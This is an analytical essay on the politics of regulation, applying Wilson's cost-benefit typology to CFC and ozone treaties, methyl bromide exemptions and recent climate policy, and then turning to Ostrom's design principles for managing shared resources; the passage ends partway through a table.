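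The alliance can also change what a rule requires. Power stations in the 1970s could often reduce sulphur pollution cheaply by burning low-sulphur coal from the western states. In *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), which DeLong cites, Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler describe how environmentalists and eastern producers of high-sulphur coal backed a rule requiring expensive scrubbers instead. New power stations had to install these devices, which remove sulphur from the smoke, even if they burned cleaner coal. The rule protected the eastern producers' market but made the country pay more than necessary for cleaner air.

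In Lancieri and colleagues' collection, Susan Dudley, a former head of the White House office that reviews regulations, suggests more recent examples. Amazon supports a higher federal minimum wage, which would hurt its smaller competitors more than Amazon itself. Carmakers endorsed tighter national fuel standards in 2009, perhaps to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

These explanations are guesses about motive. A firm may also support a rule because it expects to lose the fight against it and wants some influence over the details. In that case its support did not cause the rule, so supporting Yandle's theory requires evidence that the rule would have failed without the firm. Sunstein points out that a rule that profits a firm may still benefit society, depending on its total costs and benefits.

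### Choosing the right type

A bill is hard to classify when it has a hidden bootlegger, a group that quietly profits from the regulation, because the bill then has a concentrated benefit as well as a diffuse one. Wilson classified policies by their perceived costs and benefits, which suits a theory of behaviour because people act on what they perceive. Carmakers, for example, fought the rear-view camera rule even though car buyers may have paid for much of it in the end. Sometimes, though, nobody knows who will bear the costs or receive the benefits. Peter Schuck raised this objection in another review of Wilson's book, and DeLong considers it crucial.

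A policy's type can also depend on what it is compared with. Gustavsson gives the example of a Swedish proposal to cut the tax rate on one income bracket from 65% to 60%. The cut benefits a few people at the expense of many compared with the existing rate, but even the lower rate takes from a few to benefit many compared with having no income tax. A single reform may also belong to several types. Sweden reduced the number of local districts from 2,500 to 277 between 1951 and 1979. This had small effects on most citizens, but amateur local politicians lost their positions, and professionals such as teachers, doctors and engineers gained.

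Gustavsson compares Wilson's scheme with an older one by Theodore Lowi, who classified policies by how the government coerces people. A traffic law, for instance, threatens individual drivers, while a change in interest rates affects investors without singling anyone out. Lowi expected bargaining among interest groups to dominate regulation, and Wilson cited the car safety laws as evidence against this. Gustavsson proposes combining the schemes and hypothesizes that the form of coercion shapes who takes part, while the distribution of gains and losses from a particular change affects how intensely they fight.

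Kellow prefers a scheme based on costs and benefits, partly because Lowi's has no place for rules that restrain a few firms in the public interest. He also accepts that a policy can change type, since politicians define policies to attract support or avoid opposition. For example, closing one tax loophole hurts a few organised taxpayers and helps a diffuse public. In the American tax reform of 1986, Congress closed dozens together and cut tax rates, which gave the reform organised supporters among those who would gain from lower rates.

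But if politicians can change the distribution of costs and benefits, that distribution is partly a result of politics and cannot fully explain the politics. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* therefore classifies issues by which sides are organised. Organisation is easier to observe, but starting from it leaves out Wilson's explanation of why only some groups organise.

### Does the typology predict who wins?

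American trucking offers a rough test, because the outcome changed while the main stakes stayed the same. In 1970 and 1971 Peltzman served on a government committee that considered allowing more competition in freight transport. Truckers and their union lobbied hard against it. The railways and the businesses that shipped goods stood to gain, but did not lobby actively for reform. This fits poorly with Olson's theory, since the large railways each had a great deal at stake. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, warned that the truckers had frightened many members of Congress, and the plan failed.

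In 1975 Ford, by then president, made the same reform a priority. Within five years, every item on the committee's list had become law. Peltzman explains that inflation had made falling prices politically valuable, and that Congress was tired of covering bankrupt railways' losses. Wilson's scheme correctly identifies the truckers as the organised opponents, but it does not predict that they would win in 1971 and lose by 1980.

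The agencies in Wilson's book illustrate his types but cannot show how often each type leads to the expected result, because by his own account he chose them "by no particular plan". He also rejected any single explanation of all regulatory politics and stressed the influence of ideas, including what officials had learned in college.

The political scientist Gunnar Trumbull went further in *Strength in Numbers* (2012), arguing that diffuse interests win quite often. His cases include European farm policy and American drug regulation. He argues that a group's main problem is persuading officials that its demands are legitimate, and that companies may need activists or regulators as allies to do so. If he is right, a small industry gains less from being easy to organise than Olson's logic implies, at least when it cannot present its interest as the public's.

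## Ozone regulation in Wilson's scheme

Ozone regulation began as entrepreneurial politics, in which a few firms bear the cost and the whole public benefits. By 1987 the largest CFC producers expected to profit from an international treaty, and much of the cost was shifting to people who bought refrigerators and air conditioners.

| Stage | Who expected to lose | Who expected to gain | Closest type | Result |
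|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spray cans, 1974–1978 | A few CFC producers | The public | Entrepreneurial | American ban |
| Other CFC uses, 1980–1985 | CFC producers and the industries that used CFCs | The public | Entrepreneurial | No new American controls |
| CFCs, from 1986 | Equipment buyers and small producers | The public and the largest producers | Client, but with a public benefit | Treaty, then a full phase-out |
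| Methyl bromide, from 1992 | Its producers and some fruit and vegetable growers | The public | Entrepreneurial | Ban with large exemptions |

### The campaign against spray cans

According to *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe's 1997 study of DuPont's strategy, the company had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's in the mid-1970s. It sold CFCs as Freon. After Molina and Rowland published their warning in 1974, DuPont and other chemical companies spent 3 to 5 million dollars on research into the theory and asked the government to wait two or three years for the results. A DuPont spokesman said more than 200,000 jobs depended on CFCs. The company also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

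The scientists and environmental groups on the other side had an easy target in spray cans, which accounted for about half of American CFC use. Shoppers could switch to pump sprays at little or no cost. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs. Other companies followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC aerosols and New York required warning labels. Congress amended the Clean Air Act in August 1977, and in March 1978 the federal government banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols.

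This was an unusually easy victory for a diffuse public over a concentrated industry. The companies that filled spray cans could readily change propellants and had reputations to protect, so the CFC producers lost their natural allies. Consumers had also stopped buying much of the product before the law banned it.

The ban still hurt the producers. European companies such as Britain's ICI and France's Atochem kept selling CFCs for aerosols, and Maxwell and Briscoe report that American manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. This left them with too much capacity, and the inflation-adjusted price of CFCs did not rise for more than a decade.

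### Why controls stalled

In 1980, after the National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16%, the EPA proposed to extend controls to other uses of CFCs. DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which brought together producers and the companies that used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and electronics. These users had good reason to join because they had no cheap replacement.

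The proposal failed, but the Alliance may have had little to do with it. Many people thought the spray-can ban had dealt with the problem, and the press lost interest. In 1982 and 1983 the Academy lowered its estimate of ozone loss to between 2% and 4%. The new Reagan administration was also hostile to regulation. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that industry no longer needed a lobby to prevent further rules.

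DuPont and ICI also stopped researching substitutes around 1981, because the substitutes cost several times as much as CFCs and no customer would pay the difference while CFCs were legal. DuPont had spent about 70 million dollars on this research in the late 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*.

ICI was Britain's largest CFC producer and its largest industrial firm. Gareau (2010), in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, suggests that the British government rejected controls partly because of ICI's position and Margaret Thatcher's dislike of regulation. European producers also still had a large aerosol market to lose.

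### Did producers expand in expectation of a treaty?

World production of the two main CFCs fell by 3.5% a year from 1974 to 1982, then grew by 6.2% a year from 1983 to 1987. Some of this growth may have been strategic, because treaties often set cuts as a percentage of past output. The Montreal Protocol used output in 1986. A producer that expanded from 100 tonnes to 120 before having to halve its output could still make 60 tonnes, instead of 50.

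Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003), in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, looked for such behaviour in annual data from 1958 to 1987. Their model has two players, the United States and the other main producing countries, and estimates how much each raised its output for every extra tonne the other produced.

| Response to one extra tonne from the other side (tonnes) | 1958–1974 | 1975–1982 | 1983–1987 |
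|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Other producing countries | 1.06 | 1.69 | 1.78 |

Auffhammer and colleagues estimate that the changes since the first period added about 200,000 tonnes of CFCs in the years before the treaty, roughly 1% of all the CFCs ever made, and attribute this to anticipation of the treaty. But most of the change in both rows had already happened by the 1975–1982 period, before governments were negotiating controls. The American aerosol ban explains this earlier change better, since American firms lost a market and foreign firms did not. The later change, from 1.69 to 1.78, is small and based on five years of data. The results are therefore better evidence that foreign producers gained from the unilateral American ban than that they were preparing for a treaty.

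### DuPont changes sides

British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. The following spring, environmental groups demanded immediate cuts, and EPA officials said that only an 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began to model the effects of growing CFC production. They found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. The company's managers accepted that production should stop growing, and in September DuPont publicly supported international limits, just after the Alliance did.

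DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years to replace CFCs, while the EPA wanted a complete phase-out within about ten. The European producers suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough, and they would accept only limits that left room for some growth. Atochem opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended.

In March 1988, soon after an international panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. West Germany's largest producer, Hoechst, endorsed an eventual phase-out that December and in 1989 set itself a deadline of 1995. Falkner argues that these announcements made stricter rules politically possible, because governments relied on the companies to tell them how fast industry could change.

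### Were the substitutes ready?

One explanation for DuPont's shift is that it already had alternatives to CFCs to sell. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* reports that DuPont identified HFC-134a, later the leading substitute for CFCs in refrigeration, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. The company also applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the treaty.

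Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested this explanation by counting American patents that mentioned any of 14 potential substitutes. There were few before 1987, and the number was not rising. Using other industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone as a comparison, Dugoua found that the treaty increased patenting on substitutes by about 400%. A second method, which weights the comparison chemicals to match the substitutes' earlier history, gives about 135%.

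The timing of the patents is also evidence against a hidden breakthrough. Patents rose gradually after the treaty, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. If companies had been concealing finished inventions, they should have rushed to patent them as soon as the treaty created a market. Some of the increase may still reflect decisions made before the treaty, since DuPont revived its research programme in 1986.

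The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Chemists had known of the likely substitutes for decades, but companies still had to test them for toxicity, learn to make them cheaply in bulk and redesign equipment to use them. DuPont spent more than $30 million on this work in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989. DuPont's knowledge of the substitutes also cannot explain why it changed its position in 1986, because it already knew about HFC-134a in 1980, when it was organising resistance to the EPA.

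### Profit, fear and science

CFC producers could expect better margins from substitutes. CFCs had become a cheap bulk product, and forecasts put the price of the substitutes at five to ten times as much. The substitutes were also harder to make, so fewer companies could compete. A producer that sold 40 tonnes of a substitute at six times the price per tonne in place of every 100 tonnes of CFCs would increase its revenue by 140%. A refrigerator containing 2 dollars' worth of CFCs would need 12 dollars' worth of that substitute if it used the same amount, and few buyers would notice the extra 10 dollars. The switch required government action because no refrigerator maker would choose the more expensive chemical while its rivals could still buy CFCs.

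DuPont could also afford the risk, since CFCs brought in only 2% of its revenue in 1987. The figure for Hoechst was about 0.5%. Some observers have suggested that DuPont wanted to drop products whose patents were expiring, but its officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that this was not a motive. CFCs dated from 1928, so any patents on the basic chemicals would have lapsed long before then.

Like the substitutes, low profits do not explain the timing of DuPont's support, since its margins were already poor in 1980. By 1986, however, the company expected regulation whether it agreed or not. Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless industry acted. DuPont knew from the aerosol ban what it could lose if only American companies had to comply. A treaty would also bind ICI and Atochem, and DuPont's support depended on assurances from American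 officials that the treaty's terms would give European producers no advantage.

Campaigners and EPA officials could make regulation seem likely without intense public pressure. Dialogue Earth cites a poll from the winter of 1987–1988 in which Americans ranked ozone depletion fourteenth among 28 environmental problems. The government's own cost-benefit work, which favoured controls, also made regulation seem more likely.

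DuPont said that it followed the science, and an executive told Congress that nobody had discussed money in the week of the 1988 decision. New evidence preceded both of DuPont's announcements, and McFarland was the only industry scientist on the 1988 panel. But in 1987 the company still maintained that the science justified a limit on production, not an immediate cut. European producers had access to much the same evidence and resisted for longer. Reputation also mattered, at least in 1988, when DuPont's head of external affairs argued that the company should announce its phase-out before a competitor took the credit.

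The best explanation combines these motives. Science and campaigning made regulation likely, the memory of the aerosol ban made a treaty preferable to American rules alone, and the prospect of selling substitutes made the treaty attractive. Without the threat of regulation, DuPont would probably have held the same position in 1986 as in 1980.

### From Olsonian to Stiglerian rules

Oye and Maxwell (1994), in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, distinguish two situations that match this change. In an "Olsonian" situation, the rule burdens the firms it regulates, as in entrepreneurial politics, and tends to be unstable because they fight it. In a "Stiglerian" situation, the firms benefit from the rule, as in client politics, and it tends to last because they lobby for it. In Oye and Maxwell's Stiglerian cases, the firms' gain coincides with a cleaner environment.

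The fight over spray cans fit Olson's theory. The CFC phase-out came to largely fit Stigler's theory for DuPont and the other big producers, who could sell substitutes in a market that few others could enter. Small producers were worse off. Gareau notes that the three smallest American CFC makers had all been sold by 1989.

The large producers were probably better off with the treaty than with strict rules in their own country alone, but whether they were better off than with no rules at all is disputed. Maxwell and Briscoe think the treaty turned a marginal business into a more lucrative one. Falkner calls it a second-best outcome for companies that had fought regulation for more than ten years and then had to pay for the conversion. Edward Parson, whose history of ozone policy Gareau relies on, takes the middle view that the new markets were risky, but that barriers to entry could make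 them more attractive than CFCs for the largest firms.

The producers also did not keep all the gains. Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs. Electronics companies, which had used CFCs to clean circuit boards, switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned the process so that the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of the CFC they had used fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. In Germany, Greenpeace helped a struggling refrigerator maker launch a model cooled by hydrocarbons, and by 1996 such models had 90% of the household market. This hurt Hoechst, which had planned to sell HFCs as the refrigerant.

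Some substitutes soon became targets of regulation themselves. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) damage ozone, though less than CFCs do. Producers had supported controls on CFCs as they moved away from them, but they wanted to sell HCFCs for decades and resisted controls on them. DuPont and Atochem, which had invested heavily in HCFCs, lobbied for late deadlines, and the American and French governments supported them. ICI had moved more quickly into HFCs, which contain no chlorine, and tried to persuade the British government that an early switch was feasible. Most European governments then pressed for an earlier end to HCFCs, a near reversal of the positions of the mid-1980s. In 1992 the parties agreed to phase out most HCFCs by 2020 but let some uses continue until 2030.

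Oye and Maxwell suggest that a government facing an Olsonian situation can imitate a Stiglerian one by compensating the firms that lose. The ozone treaty compensated large producers without paying them directly, because the phase-out created the market for substitutes. It did less for industries that owned equipment designed for CFCs. American carmakers warned that 140 million cars would need CFCs for air-conditioning repairs, and the government asked DuPont to keep making CFCs for a year longer than it had planned.

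### Methyl bromide

Growers use methyl bromide, a gas that destroys ozone, to sterilise soil before planting. The United States used about 25,000 tonnes in 1991, almost 40% of the world total. About half went to Florida tomatoes and California strawberries.

The companies that made methyl bromide had no replacement to sell, including Atochem, which did have substitutes for its CFCs. Growers feared losing sales to foreign competitors. CFCs were a tiny part of the cost of a refrigerator, but a strawberry grower without methyl bromide might harvest less from every field. The costs of a ban were therefore concentrated on producers and growers, with no new market to compensate either.

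The Clean Air Act required the United States to phase out methyl bromide by about 2000, so in 1992 the American government proposed the same date for all industrialised countries. Other governments refused, and in 1997 the parties settled on 2005. The United States then moved its own deadline back to match. The fear of a one-sided rule, which had led DuPont to seek stricter rules abroad, in this case weakened the American rule.

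The treaty also made exemptions easier to obtain for methyl bromide than for CFCs. To keep using CFCs after the phase-out, a country had to show that the use was critical for health, safety or the functioning of society. For methyl bromide, it could argue that a ban would cause "significant market disruption", and each government judged this for its own growers. The treaty's expert committee reported in 1998 that alternatives existed for 95% of methyl bromide uses. The United States still asked for large exemptions, and when other countries resisted in 2003, it threatened to leave the treaty.

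The parties gave way and allowed the United States almost 10,000 tonnes for 2005, about 40% of its use in 1991. The American exemption for 2007 was still more than 5,000 tonnes, compared with 700 for the European Union. Each exemption is a small case of client politics, since it helps a limited number of growers and slightly delays the recovery of the ozone layer, which affects everyone.

Gareau concludes that the CFC phase-out depended on economic opportunities that methyl bromide did not offer. The comparison supports this, but the two cases differ in other ways. While the parties were still negotiating, scientists lowered their estimate of methyl bromide's power to destroy ozone from 0.7 to 0.4 times that of a standard CFC. Methyl bromide's makers also sat on the expert committee from the start and disputed the alternatives, whereas the first panel on CFC technology excluded producers.

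Halons, which are used to fight fires, show that regulation does not always require a profitable substitute. Industrialised countries agreed to stop making them by 1994, before replacements were fully on the market. Users could manage without new production at little cost because they had large stocks and had been releasing most of their halons for purposes other than putting out fires.

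## Climate regulation in Wilson's scheme

CFC regulation moved from one of Wilson's types towards another over about ten years. Climate policy falls into several types at once, because governments can cut emissions with different instruments, and each instrument puts the costs on different people.

| Instrument | Who pays | Who gains, apart from the climate benefit | Closest type | Case and result |
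|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax | Fossil fuel companies and their customers | Whoever receives the revenue | Entrepreneurial, partly majoritarian | Washington State: voters rejected it in 2018 |
| Limits on power plants | Owners of coal and gas plants, and some customers | Makers of cleaner equipment | Entrepreneurial | US standards of 2024: mostly repealed in 2026 |
| Subsidies for clean energy | Taxpayers | Clean-energy companies and their customers | Client | US tax credits of 2022: mostly cut in 2025 |
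| Carbon price with rebates | Households that use a lot of fuel | Households that use little | Majoritarian | Canada's household charge: ended in 2025 |

All four also have a diffuse benefit, slightly less warming, but most of it goes to foreigners and people not yet born. In Wilson's scheme, these beneficiaries count as a diffuse public like any other, although a policy entrepreneur can mobilise only people who vote.

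### Four instruments and their fates

In 2018 Washington State voters considered a fee that was in effect a carbon tax, starting at 15 dollars a tonne. It would have added about 13 cents to a gallon of petrol, and oil companies could have passed much of that on to drivers. The companies still supplied most of the more than 30 million dollars spent against the fee, about twice what its supporters spent, and about 57% of voters rejected it. The companies faced a concentrated loss, as in entrepreneurial politics, and drivers were their natural allies because each faced a small but visible loss. In 2021 the legislature instead adopted a carbon market with free permits for some industries. BP, a leading donor to the campaign against the fee, supported the new law, and in 2024 voters rejected its repeal by a wide margin.

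Limits on power plants put the cost on fewer parties. In April 2024 the EPA issued standards that assumed many coal plants and new gas plants could capture their carbon dioxide and store it underground. On 14 September 2026 it repealed most of these standards, including all those for existing coal plants. The EPA (2026) estimates that the repeal will save up to $310 billion. The association of investor-owned utilities supported repealing the carbon capture requirements (Lutz and Lawrence, 2026, *EPA scraps Biden power plant GHG rules, moves to eliminate other standards*). Adopting such limits is entrepreneurial politics, but repealing them is closer to client politics, because the gains go to utilities and coal producers while the extra warming affects everyone.

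Compliance costs explain less well why the EPA has also proposed to repeal the remaining standards, since by its own estimate this would save only 370 million dollars over 20 years. The repeal's legal effect may matter more. CBS News' *EPA to eliminate limits on climate pollution from power plants* (2026) cites sources who expected immediate lawsuits but also thought the repeal could prevent future administrations from regulating these emissions. The EPA had already announced in February 2026 that it was withdrawing the endangerment finding, its 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health. In the same package it repealed the emission standards for cars and trucks, according to Linklaters' *Trump administration repeals GHG endangerment finding and vehicle emission standards* (2026).

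The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave tax credits to companies that built wind farms, solar plants and battery factories, and to people who bought electric cars. Under client politics, these subsidies should have been safer from repeal, because the companies would defend them and taxpayers would hardly notice the cost. In August 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their leaders not to repeal all of the credits. But in July 2025 Congress ended or cut nearly every energy credit that the 2022 law created or expanded, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Only two House Republicans voted against the final bill.

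The cuts were uneven. Wind and solar projects qualify for the clean electricity credits only if they began construction before 5 July 2026 or start producing power before 2028. Other technologies can qualify for the full credits if construction begins before 2034, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Technology-Neutral Clean Electricity Tax Credits Under the IRA and the OBBBA*. Nuclear and geothermal companies kept many of their incentives, while buyers of electric cars lost theirs after September 2025. Wilson's scheme can explain why some credits survived, but wind and solar companies were organised too, and they lost partly because the credits had become a partisan issue and partly because Congress wanted the money for tax cuts, which also had organised supporters.

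A carbon price with rebates returns the revenue to households, often in equal amounts. Suppose the price is 50 dollars a tonne and the average household emits 10 tonnes a year, so every household gets back 500 dollars. A household that emits 6 tonnes pays 300 dollars and gains 200 overall, while one that emits 20 tonnes pays 1,000 and loses 500. Both gains and losses are small and widely spread, as in majoritarian politics.

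Canada introduced a carbon charge with household rebates in 2019 for provinces without an adequate carbon price of their own. Most households received more in rebates than they paid in direct charges, according to the Parliamentary Budget Officer, but the opposition Conservatives campaigned to "axe the tax". Mark Carney's government ended the household charge in April 2025, although his party had introduced it. The government kept a separate carbon price for large industrial emitters, so the price with concentrated payers outlasted the one with diffuse payers, contrary to what Olson's logic suggests. The industrial price was easier to accept because firms paid only for emissions above a benchmark and few voters saw it on a bill.

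### Free riding or domestic conflict?

Each of these contests took place inside one country, among people who disagreed about who should pay. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued that conflict between domestic winners and losers is enough to explain weak climate policy, which is often attributed to free riding among states.

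Aklin and Mildenberger tested two predictions that they drew from the free-riding account. If that account is right, governments will do more when others do more and less when others do less, and they will do little unless a treaty limits free riding. Aklin and Mildenberger reviewed national policies using quantitative data, archives and interviews with political elites, and found little support for either prediction. For example, Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990, two years before governments adopted the climate convention. The European Union opened its carbon market in 2005, although the United States had rejected Kyoto four years earlier.

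They also argued that much of the usual evidence for free riding is equally consistent with domestic conflict. For example, a senator who refuses to support emissions cuts until China makes them may fear free riding or may be protecting a coal industry at home.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) objected in *Comment*, a response in the same journal, that standard models of collective action imply neither prediction. If they are right, the evidence cannot count against those models.

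A model by Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy*, helps to show why. In it, each government chooses the carbon price *τ* that is best for its own people, taking other countries' cuts as given:

*τ* = *P* × *b*′(*A*)

Here *P* is the country's population, *A* is the total of all countries' cuts, and *b*′(*A*) is what one more tonne of cuts is worth to each person. The price is above zero as long as further cuts are worth something, so a free-riding government still acts without a treaty, but does less than would be best for the world. If other countries cut more, *A* rises and *b*′(*A*) stays the same or falls. The government therefore keeps its price the same or lowers it, rather than raising it to match the others' efforts.

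Finland's tax and Europe's persistence are therefore compatible with free riding. Reciprocity does appear in models where governments interact repeatedly and can threaten to stop cutting emissions if others stop. But the theory is hard to test until someone specifies which version applies, because it allows governments to match others' cuts, ignore them or do the reverse.

Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) replied in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* that evidence for free riding was still missing. Kennard and Schnakenberg have the stronger argument about what the models imply, but their objection only removes some evidence against free riding and provides no evidence that it occurs.

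### Do larger countries set higher carbon prices?

The equation also gives a prediction that distinguishes free riding from other explanations. If two countries are otherwise alike, one with 100 million people keeps ten times as much of the benefit of its own cuts as one with 10 million, so its carbon price should be ten times as high. A government that cared about the whole world's welfare would set the same price whatever its country's population.

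Schmidt and colleagues compared countries' carbon prices in 2020, averaged over all their emissions, and allowed for differences such as income and expected climate damage. They found no sign that larger countries set higher prices. This is stronger evidence than the earlier examples because it tests a prediction of a standard model.

The test is still not conclusive. Carbon prices leave out regulations and subsidies, which the United States in particular has relied on. There are also few very large countries, and they differ in many ways besides population. Finally, the test addresses only whether free riding is the main cause of weak policy. Free riding could be one of several causes and leave no clear pattern in the prices.

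Schmidt and colleagues cite a survey in which experts from the UN climate convention and the UN's scientific panel on climate rated opposition from special interests as the most important obstacle to climate policy. The experts rated free riding as very important less often than most other obstacles. The two obstacles may need different remedies. If industries oppose climate policy because they fear foreign competition, a government can tax the carbon in imports, whereas free riding by other governments may call for trade sanctions.

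### Voters and conditional pledges

More than 120 countries have made part of their Paris commitments conditional on foreign money or on other countries' efforts. If fear of free riding makes voters reluctant to accept climate policy, conditional commitments should reassure them. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, tested this in October 2021 with three experiments in ten high-emitting countries, including China, India and the United States. They surveyed at least 1,000 people online in each country.

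In one experiment, respondents read that countries needed to cut emissions by an average of 30% by 2030 to keep the planet safe, and then chose a target for their own country. Later they saw another country's hypothetical pledge, which depended on their first answer, and chose again. Someone who had chosen 40% might see an unconditional pledge of 30%, 40% or 50%, or a pledge of 30% or 40% with 10 points more if other countries did the same. Only the unconditional 50% raised the respondent's target, and only slightly. A pledge of 30% plus a conditional 10 points led to a lower target than an unconditional 40%.

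In another experiment, respondents chose which of two developing countries should get priority for financial and technical help. They preferred countries that promised larger unconditional cuts. Making the last 10 points of a cut conditional on aid usually reduced support, except when the country had already promised a great deal. Yet many governments that seek aid make small unconditional pledges and large conditional ones.

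In the remaining experiment, respondents compared pairs of pledges for their own country. They preferred unconditional pledges when ambition was low. When ambition was high, making the last 10 points conditional on other countries' efforts increased support by about 5 percentage points.

Aklin and colleagues conclude that the public cares less about what other countries do than most accounts assume. Their results only partly support this. Respondents lowered their own target when the foreign pledge was lower, which looks like reciprocity, and they wanted others to share the burden of the largest cuts. Telling people that a 30% cut would keep the planet safe may also have made an unconditional 30% cut seem like a duty.

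Other surveys have found mixed results. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, studied 26 countries and found little sign that people want their own country to do less when others fall short, though they want it to do more when others do more. *They reduce, we reduce*, a survey of 4,000 people in China, India, Japan and the United States, links support for climate policy at home to the effort people perceive abroad. But this may be because people who favour climate policy notice more of that effort.

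Governments may also pay more attention than voters do to what other governments do. Rowan (2025), in *From Gridlock to Ratchet*, found that countries made stronger pledges at the 2021 Glasgow summit if their closest political partners had set strong targets under the Paris Agreement. This counts against the idea that governments act regardless of what others do, but it does not prove that one country's pledge caused another's, because close partners may have similar politics.

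Early action can also change the problem. Thomas Hale's *Catalytic cooperation* describes how a critical mass of first movers could create collective action over time. For example, German subsidies in the 2000s helped create the market in which solar panels became cheap, and countries that had paid nothing towards the subsidies then had a reason to buy the panels.

### Owners against owners

Domestic conflicts can also change over time. *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2020) describes a contest between two kinds of asset owner. Climate policy threatens the owners of climate-forcing assets, such as oil fields, coal plants and cattle farms. Warming threatens the owners of climate-vulnerable assets, such as coastal houses, fisheries and farms in dry regions. Many people and companies own both kinds. The paper's definition of an asset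 includes labour, so a coal miner whose skills are worth little elsewhere also has something to lose.

Colgan and colleagues assume that owners of more valuable assets have more political power, so a policy win for one side makes its next win easier. Suppose coal companies are worth 100 billion dollars, owners threatened by warming hold assets worth 40 billion, and each side spends 0.1% of its wealth on lobbying. The coal companies then spend 100 million dollars and their opponents 40 million. If the opponents still win a rule that halves the value of the coal companies, the companies' lobbying budget falls to 50 million and the next rule is easier to pass. If the opponents lose, further warming reduces their wealth and their lobbying budget. Policy may also swing back and forth when neither side can win for long.

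They call the conflict existential when an owner could completely lose something of central importance. Bełchatów, a Polish town of 60,000, depends on a coal mine and power plants that directly employ 8,000 people, and it venerates the patron saint of miners. Its residents would see a closure as more than an ordinary business loss.

Colgan and colleagues use the model to explain how climate policy moved through Wilson's types. Until the mid-1990s, fossil fuel companies received subsidies at the public's expense, which is client politics, while environmentalists tried to mobilise a diffuse public, which is entrepreneurial politics. Owners of assets threatened by climate change barely knew they were at risk. From the late 1990s, both sides had more to fear and began to organise, which is closer to interest-group politics. The five largest private oil companies came to spend more than 200 million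 dollars a year on climate lobbying. On the other side, investors with 22 trillion dollars in assets urged governments in 2017 to keep supporting the Paris Agreement, and California crab fishermen sued 30 fossil fuel companies in 2018. As warming and regulation affect more people, Colgan and colleagues expect some of the conflict to become majoritarian.

Clean-energy companies have only a small part in the model, but they can push policy towards interest-group politics faster than threatened homeowners can. A battery maker gains directly from a limit on emissions and can start lobbying for it at once. Some carmakers that used to resist climate rules now support them because they hope to sell electric cars. American utilities and solar companies already fight over how much households should be paid for the solar power they sell to the grid, with organised interests on both sides.

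Oil companies do not always oppose climate rules outright. ExxonMobil backed a US plan for a carbon tax that would return its revenue to the public as dividends. Congress never adopted the plan. Colgan and colleagues interpret ExxonMobil's support as an attempt to prevent costlier regulation.

The American subsidy cuts of 2025 show that an industry can organise and still lose. The model allows for reversals, so the cuts do not refute it, but they are evidence against the idea that subsidies will steadily build a lobby strong enough to protect those subsidies. Losing may also leave wind and solar companies weaker in the next political fight.

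### Which account fits better

Domestic conflict explains the record better than free riding among states does. Colgan and colleagues point out that the Saudi government has worked to undermine the UN scientific report on limiting warming to 1.5°C. A free rider would want other countries to cut their emissions while it did nothing, but Saudi Arabia has reason to oppose cuts anywhere because they reduce demand for its oil. American policy on Kyoto is also a poor example of free riding, because the treaty's estimated cost to the United States exceeded its benefit even if every party complied.

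However, the distribution of costs and benefits does not explain the timing of the American repeals. Utilities, coal producers and solar companies had much the same interests in 2024 as in 2026, but the party in power had changed.

Domestic conflict cannot fully replace the international problem either, because a climate rule's supporters at home are weaker when emissions cross borders. Suppose warming is likely to destroy a million-dollar house on the Florida coast, and an American rule would reduce the chance of this by one percentage point. The rule is worth only $10,000 to the homeowner, while the owner of a coal plant that it would close stands to lose the whole plant. The homeowner would have far more reason to campaign for the rule if it also led other countries to cut their emissions. Supporters of ozone regulation were in a much stronger position, because the EPA estimated that the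 United States would gain even by acting alone.

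## Ostrom's conditions for cooperation, applied to ozone and climate

The Florida homeowner's case for an emissions rule depends on whether other countries will respond with their own cuts, which requires trust between governments with no authority above them. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how trust develops in much smaller groups. *Governing the Commons* (1990) covers communities that share fisheries, forests and irrigation canals, where each user gains by taking more but all lose if most do. Ostrom found that many groups made and enforced their own rules, some for generations. Scholars had often assumed that such users could not organise themselves, and had recommended private ownership or government control.

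### Eight design principles

The rules varied too much from place to place to serve as a recipe, but the long-lived groups shared eight general features, which Ostrom called design principles. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested these on 77 cases from later studies. They split three of the principles into two parts each, then recorded which principles or parts were present in each case and whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term. Many studies do not mention every principle, so the totals in the table differ.

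| Principle | In plain words | Successes with it | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear membership | Everyone knows who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| 1. Clear limits | Everyone knows where the resource begins and ends | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
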